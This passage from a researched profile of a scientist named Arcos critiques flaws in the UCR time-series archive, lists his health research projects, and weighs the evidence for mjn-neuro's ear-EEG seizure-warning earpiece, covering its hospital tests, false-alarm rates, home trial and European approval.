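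In *TimEE*, Küken, Hoo and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a small network entirely on artificial time series. Of the methods they tested, it came first at ranking the possible labels (measured by ROC AUC) and third on accuracy. They did not test HIVE-COTE 2.0, so TimEE may not be the best method overall.

All these rankings depend on the UCR archive, which has serious problems. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced its 128 current data sets to their origins and found that 52 pose no real prediction problem. In 41, the test data are not independent of the training data. One data set comes from a study of whether airway pressure can reveal bleeding in pigs, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording.

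This affects the 2014 study too. One of its data sets contains heart recordings from four people, and the task is to identify the person, not to detect heart problems. Five of the seven measures, including plain Euclidean distance, were at least 99.8% accurate on it. Swelam and colleagues also object to counting several channels of one recording as separate problems, as happened with the gesture data that favoured TWED. Serrà and Arcos tested the measures carefully, but this could not make up for weaknesses in the data.

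### Health projects

In his last decade at the institute, Arcos led many health projects. By his own account, he was principal investigator of all those described here except the current one on Alzheimer's disease. For the European projects, this probably means he led the institute's share.

Several of his projects were about recovery from brain injury and other cognitive problems. Cognitio (2013–2015) applied case-based reasoning, the method behind his music software, to rehabilitation after traumatic brain injury. Innobrain (2017–2019) developed technology for cognitive stimulation, and Play&Sing (2018–2021) used music in rehabilitation. He also led AMATE (2014–2015), which analysed behaviour in autism therapy, and BioMoCISVA (2018–2020), which combined monitoring of chronically ill patients with a virtual assistant.

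From 2019 Arcos worked on human reproduction. He names two projects in this area: Eurova, a European training network on the biology of egg cells, and 2019-DI-24, on using machine learning to predict which infertility treatments will work. In 2022 he started working on K-HiA, which studies how indoor air affects health.

Arcos lists his work on Eurova and K-HiA as ending in 2023. Jesús Cerquides led both projects by 2024, so he most likely took over when Arcos left the institute. Arcos also lists a current project, DREAMER, on the early detection of Alzheimer's disease.

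His project list gives titles, dates and roles but no outcomes, so it does not show that any of the projects improved diagnosis or treatment.

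## What does he work on at mjn-neuro, and how good is the evidence for the device?

At mjn-neuro, Arcos coordinates the work on seizure-warning algorithms. The earpiece records brain activity reasonably well in hospital, and the company's algorithm predicted most seizures in a test on existing hospital recordings from scalp electrodes. That test does not show that the earpiece can predict seizures in daily life. A randomised trial in patients' homes could show this, but it was still running in November 2026.

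### How the earpiece works

mjn-neuro, whose legal name is MJN Neuroserveis, is a start-up from the Girona area of Catalonia. David Blánquez, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2014, and it has been developing the earpiece since 2018, five years before Arcos joined. The device's original name was mjn-SERAS. Its new name is Episeras, according to pharmaphorum's *Wearable alert system for epileptics set for European launch*.

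The device is intended for people with drug-resistant epilepsy, meaning they still have seizures after trying at least two medicines. About 30% of people with epilepsy have this form. Even a minute's warning could give them time to sit down, move away from a cooker or call somebody.

The fullest technical description of the device is in *A prospective controlled study for EEG records comparison between Scalp-EEG and Ear-EEG* (Torres-Gaona, Blánquez and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that Arcos co-wrote. The earpiece resembles a hearing aid and has three sensors inside the ear canal. Two provide channels of EEG (electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity), and the third is a shared reference. The device takes 125 readings a second and sends them to the user's phone by Bluetooth. Because the sensors are close together, the signal is 10 to 20 decibels weaker than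 a scalp recording, with roughly a third to a tenth of the amplitude.

Software divides the recording into 60-second windows, with a new window starting every 30 seconds. For each window, it calculates more than 150 numbers, called features. Some measure the energy in a band of frequencies, and others how irregular the signal is, how its values are distributed or how closely the two channels match.

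During training, windows from the preictal period, the time just before a seizure, are labeled 1, and windows from between seizures are labeled 0. The algorithm learns which combinations of features tend to go with a 1. It needs at least four or five of the user's own seizures, so a person who has one seizure a month would have to wait several months for a personal model.

After training, the app displays the current level of risk. When the level is high, the phone vibrates, makes a sound and shows a message that the user must acknowledge. The app then stays silent for 15 or 30 minutes before asking whether a seizure happened. The company aims to give at least one minute's warning.

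The preprint does not specify what type of model uses the features, or how long before a seizure the preictal label begins. EEG is a time series, so the work suits Arcos's background, but the preprint does not list the similarity measures he compared in 2014 among its features. It is unclear how much he has changed the algorithm since he joined.

### Signal quality in hospital

The preprint reports the SERAS-EEG study, which compared the earpiece with an ordinary scalp EEG. Sixteen people with drug-resistant epilepsy and 14 healthy volunteers wore both at once in Barcelona. The researchers left two patients out of the analysis because clinical data were missing.

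They calculated how the power of each signal rose and fell over time, in random samples of two or five minutes, and measured the correlation between the two power curves rather than comparing the waveforms directly. A correlation of 1 would mean that the curves rose and fell in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

The average correlation was 0.88 across all recordings. It was 0.90 after the researchers removed sections with visible artefacts, disturbances from sources such as muscle movement or a loose sensor. The results were similar for patients and volunteers, and for seizures (0.88) and the periods between them (0.89). Nobody reported an adverse effect, although four people noticed the earpiece for the first few hours.

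These figures are good, but they compare the signals' power, and two signals can grow stronger and weaker together while differing in detail. An earlier study of a different ear-EEG device found a correlation of only 0.54. Torres-Gaona and colleagues suggest that this may be because the earlier study used a different calculation and placed a reference electrode outside the ear canal, so the difference does not show that mjn-neuro's earpiece is better. They also acknowledge that a high correlation does not prove that the ear signal retains the information needed to detect a seizure.

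The study did not test prediction or report a separate correlation for the preictal period, which matters most for a warning. Both systems together captured only 14 seizures, from nine patients. The earpiece recorded for 387 hours in total and the scalp EEG for 545, and the preprint does not explain the difference.

Five of the nine authors, including Arcos and Blánquez, worked for the company. Arcos appears to have helped with the signal analysis. The preprint came out in October 2023, seven months after he joined, and had not been peer reviewed. Staff at the clinic where the patients stayed identified the seizures, which gives some protection against bias, but company staff analysed the signals.

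### Predicting seizures from old recordings

The main published test of prediction is *Artificial intelligence system, based on mjn-SERAS algorithm, for the early detection* (2023), by Torres-Gaona, Aledo-Serrano and colleagues. Arcos was not an author. The researchers selected 50 patients with drug-resistant epilepsy that starts in one part of the brain. Three Spanish medical centres had monitored these patients between 2017 and 2021 and recorded 309 seizures. The researchers trained the algorithm on 119 of the seizures and tested it on 188.

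The algorithm missed 10 of the 188, a sensitivity of 94.7%. It also raised 22 false alarms, or 0.55 per 24 hours by the researchers' calculation. This is impressive, but the recordings came from scalp electrodes on hospital patients, while the device records two weak channels in the ear of someone walking around.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.67% to 94.73% for sensitivity, which is far too narrow for 188 seizures. A standard calculation gives roughly 90% to 97%, and even that doesn't account for several seizures coming from the same patient. The definition of a false alarm is also generous. According to the abstract, an alert was false if neither clinical signs nor an abnormal EEG followed within 30 minutes. An alert followed by an abnormal EEG but no noticeable seizure therefore seems not to count as false, though the user would probably think it was.

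For comparison, Ho, Ostrem and Hillis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in wearable seizure detection devices*, reviewed 23 studies, none of which tested mjn-neuro's earpiece. One system with electrodes behind the ears and personal models detected 69.1% of seizures, with 0.49 false alarms per 24 hours. A wristband algorithm detected 94% of seizures in adults, with 0.57 false alarms. Both recognised seizures that had already begun.

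mjn-neuro's algorithm would therefore match the wristband at a harder task, recognising a seizure before it starts. This is possible, since a scalp EEG measures brain activity directly and a wristband does not, and the studies used different patients. But it is a surprising enough result that a team with no stake in the company should repeat it.

Ho and colleagues call recent work on anticipating seizures promising, and name false alarms and the loss of data in everyday use as the main challenges. They also say that electrodes around the ear often pick up signals only from the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. This could be a problem for people whose seizures start elsewhere, such as the seven SERAS-EEG patients with frontal epilepsy. Blánquez was one of the review's peer reviewers, so it is not completely separate from the company.

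### Why false alarms matter

Sensitivity doesn't measure how often an alert is correct. In a hypothetical case, a person has four seizures in 30 days, and the device predicts three of them but also raises one false alarm a day. Its sensitivity is 75%, but only three of its 33 alerts are correct.

More generally, if a person has $N$ seizures in 30 days, the device predicts a fraction $s$ of them, and it raises $f$ false alarms a day, then

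$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{sN}{sN + 30f}$$

The share depends heavily on how often the person has seizures. Patients in the 2023 test averaged nearly four a day in hospital, partly because the researchers chose only people with at least three recorded seizures. The home trial accepts people with as few as two to four daytime seizures a month. The table shows what the same algorithm would achieve in each case.

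| Case | Seizures in 30 days | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 | 3 | 30 | 9% |
| Rates from the 2023 test, four seizures a month | 4 | 3.8 | 16.5 | 19% |
| Rates from the 2023 test, seizures as frequent as in hospital | 113 | 107 | 16.5 | 87% |

The last row is close to the 91% the researchers reported. But with four seizures a month, about four alerts in five would be false, even if the earpiece worked as well as the scalp electrodes. Wearing it for only part of the day would not help much, because it would reduce correct alerts as well as false ones.

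Some people might accept this, especially if a seizure could badly injure them and responding to an alert only means sitting down for a while. Others would start ignoring the phone. Developers can adjust an algorithm to reduce false alarms, but it will then usually miss more seizures. A systematic review, *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, describes one attempt that had this effect. It also criticises a study for leaving out the false-alarm rate and the share of time patients would spend under a warning, because readers need them to judge how usable the system would be.

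### The home trial

mjn-neuro is sponsoring a trial in Spain, the UK and Germany to test the earpiece in daily life. The protocol, by Torres-Gaona, Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the mjn-SERAS medical device for the early detection*, sets a target of 150 participants. By February 2025, the trial had enrolled 76 at six sites.

After an initial visit, the researchers assign each participant at random to use the device or join a control group. Participants wear it for at least 60 days, for 10 hours a day while awake. For the first few weeks, the device only records, so that the company can train a personal algorithm. It then sends alerts 1 to 15 minutes before an expected seizure. Participants report their seizures in the app. Software checks these reports against the EEG, and a specialist reviews the recordings.

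The trial's two main outcomes are quality of life, measured by questionnaire, and the number of accidents that seizures cause. These are good choices because a device could predict seizures accurately without making anybody safer. The trial also measures sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct. The researchers expect sensitivity above 70%, well below the 94.7% from the hospital recordings, so they seem to think prediction will be harder at home.

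The design has some weaknesses. The protocol does not specify whether the control group wears a silent earpiece or none at all. If it wears none, people with the device may report a better quality of life simply because they feel looked after. The researchers tell participants not to treat the alerts as real warnings while the device is under study. This is sensible for safety, but participants who follow the advice may not act on alerts, which would make it harder to show that the device reduces accidents. The target of 150 is not based on a calculation of how many people the trial would need to detect a difference in accidents.

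Descriptions of the trial also differ on the minimum age. CenterWatch's *Evaluation of the Epilepsy-related Quality of Life, Seizure-related Accidents*, a copy of the registration from October 2024, gives a target of 130 people aged 12 to 65. The later protocol accepts children from the age of two, although its main quality-of-life questionnaires start at 12. In the UK, the Health Research Authority's *04_SERAS_Home_RWD* gives a minimum age of 16. Some of these differences may reflect national rules or changes to the plan.

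The protocol declares no competing interests, even though Blánquez is an author and runs the company that sponsors the trial. Arcos is not an author.

The researchers expected their first results in June 2025. In November 2026, *Intelligentes Mini-EEG kann vor epileptischen Anfällen warnen* (2026), an article in the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt, reported a first interim analysis that the researchers had presented as a poster at the Neurowoche conference. According to the article, the analysis showed that the system can detect a large share of seizures in advance and considerably reduce accidents.

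This is the most encouraging evidence so far, because it concerns the earpiece itself in everyday use. But interim results can change as more people finish a trial, and a poster does not give other researchers enough detail to check the analysis. No full journal article on the results had turned up by early December 2026.

### Approval and launch

The earpiece has a CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union, and the UK equivalent, UKCA. It is a Class IIa device, the second-lowest of the EU's four main risk classes. The company describes the earpiece as the first medical device approved in Europe for seizure prediction, in its account of an EU grant on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Approval came before the home trial had produced results, so the CE mark is not evidence that the alerts prevent accidents.

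Neuraxpharm (2025), a pharmaceutical company that has worked with mjn-neuro since 2022, announced on 27 November 2025 that the device's European launch would begin in the second half of 2026. In the same announcement, Blánquez said that several clinical studies had given "solid clinical evidence" of the device's effectiveness. That claim was too strong, because mjn-neuro had by then published only one study of signal quality and one test of the algorithm on scalp recordings.

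A day later, Law (2025), in *Epileptic seizure alert wearable set to launch in Europe in 2026*, put the launch in the second quarter. The companies' own announcement is the better source for their plans. It is unclear whether the device has launched. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt described it as approved and under evaluation, and by early December no confirmation of sales had turned up.
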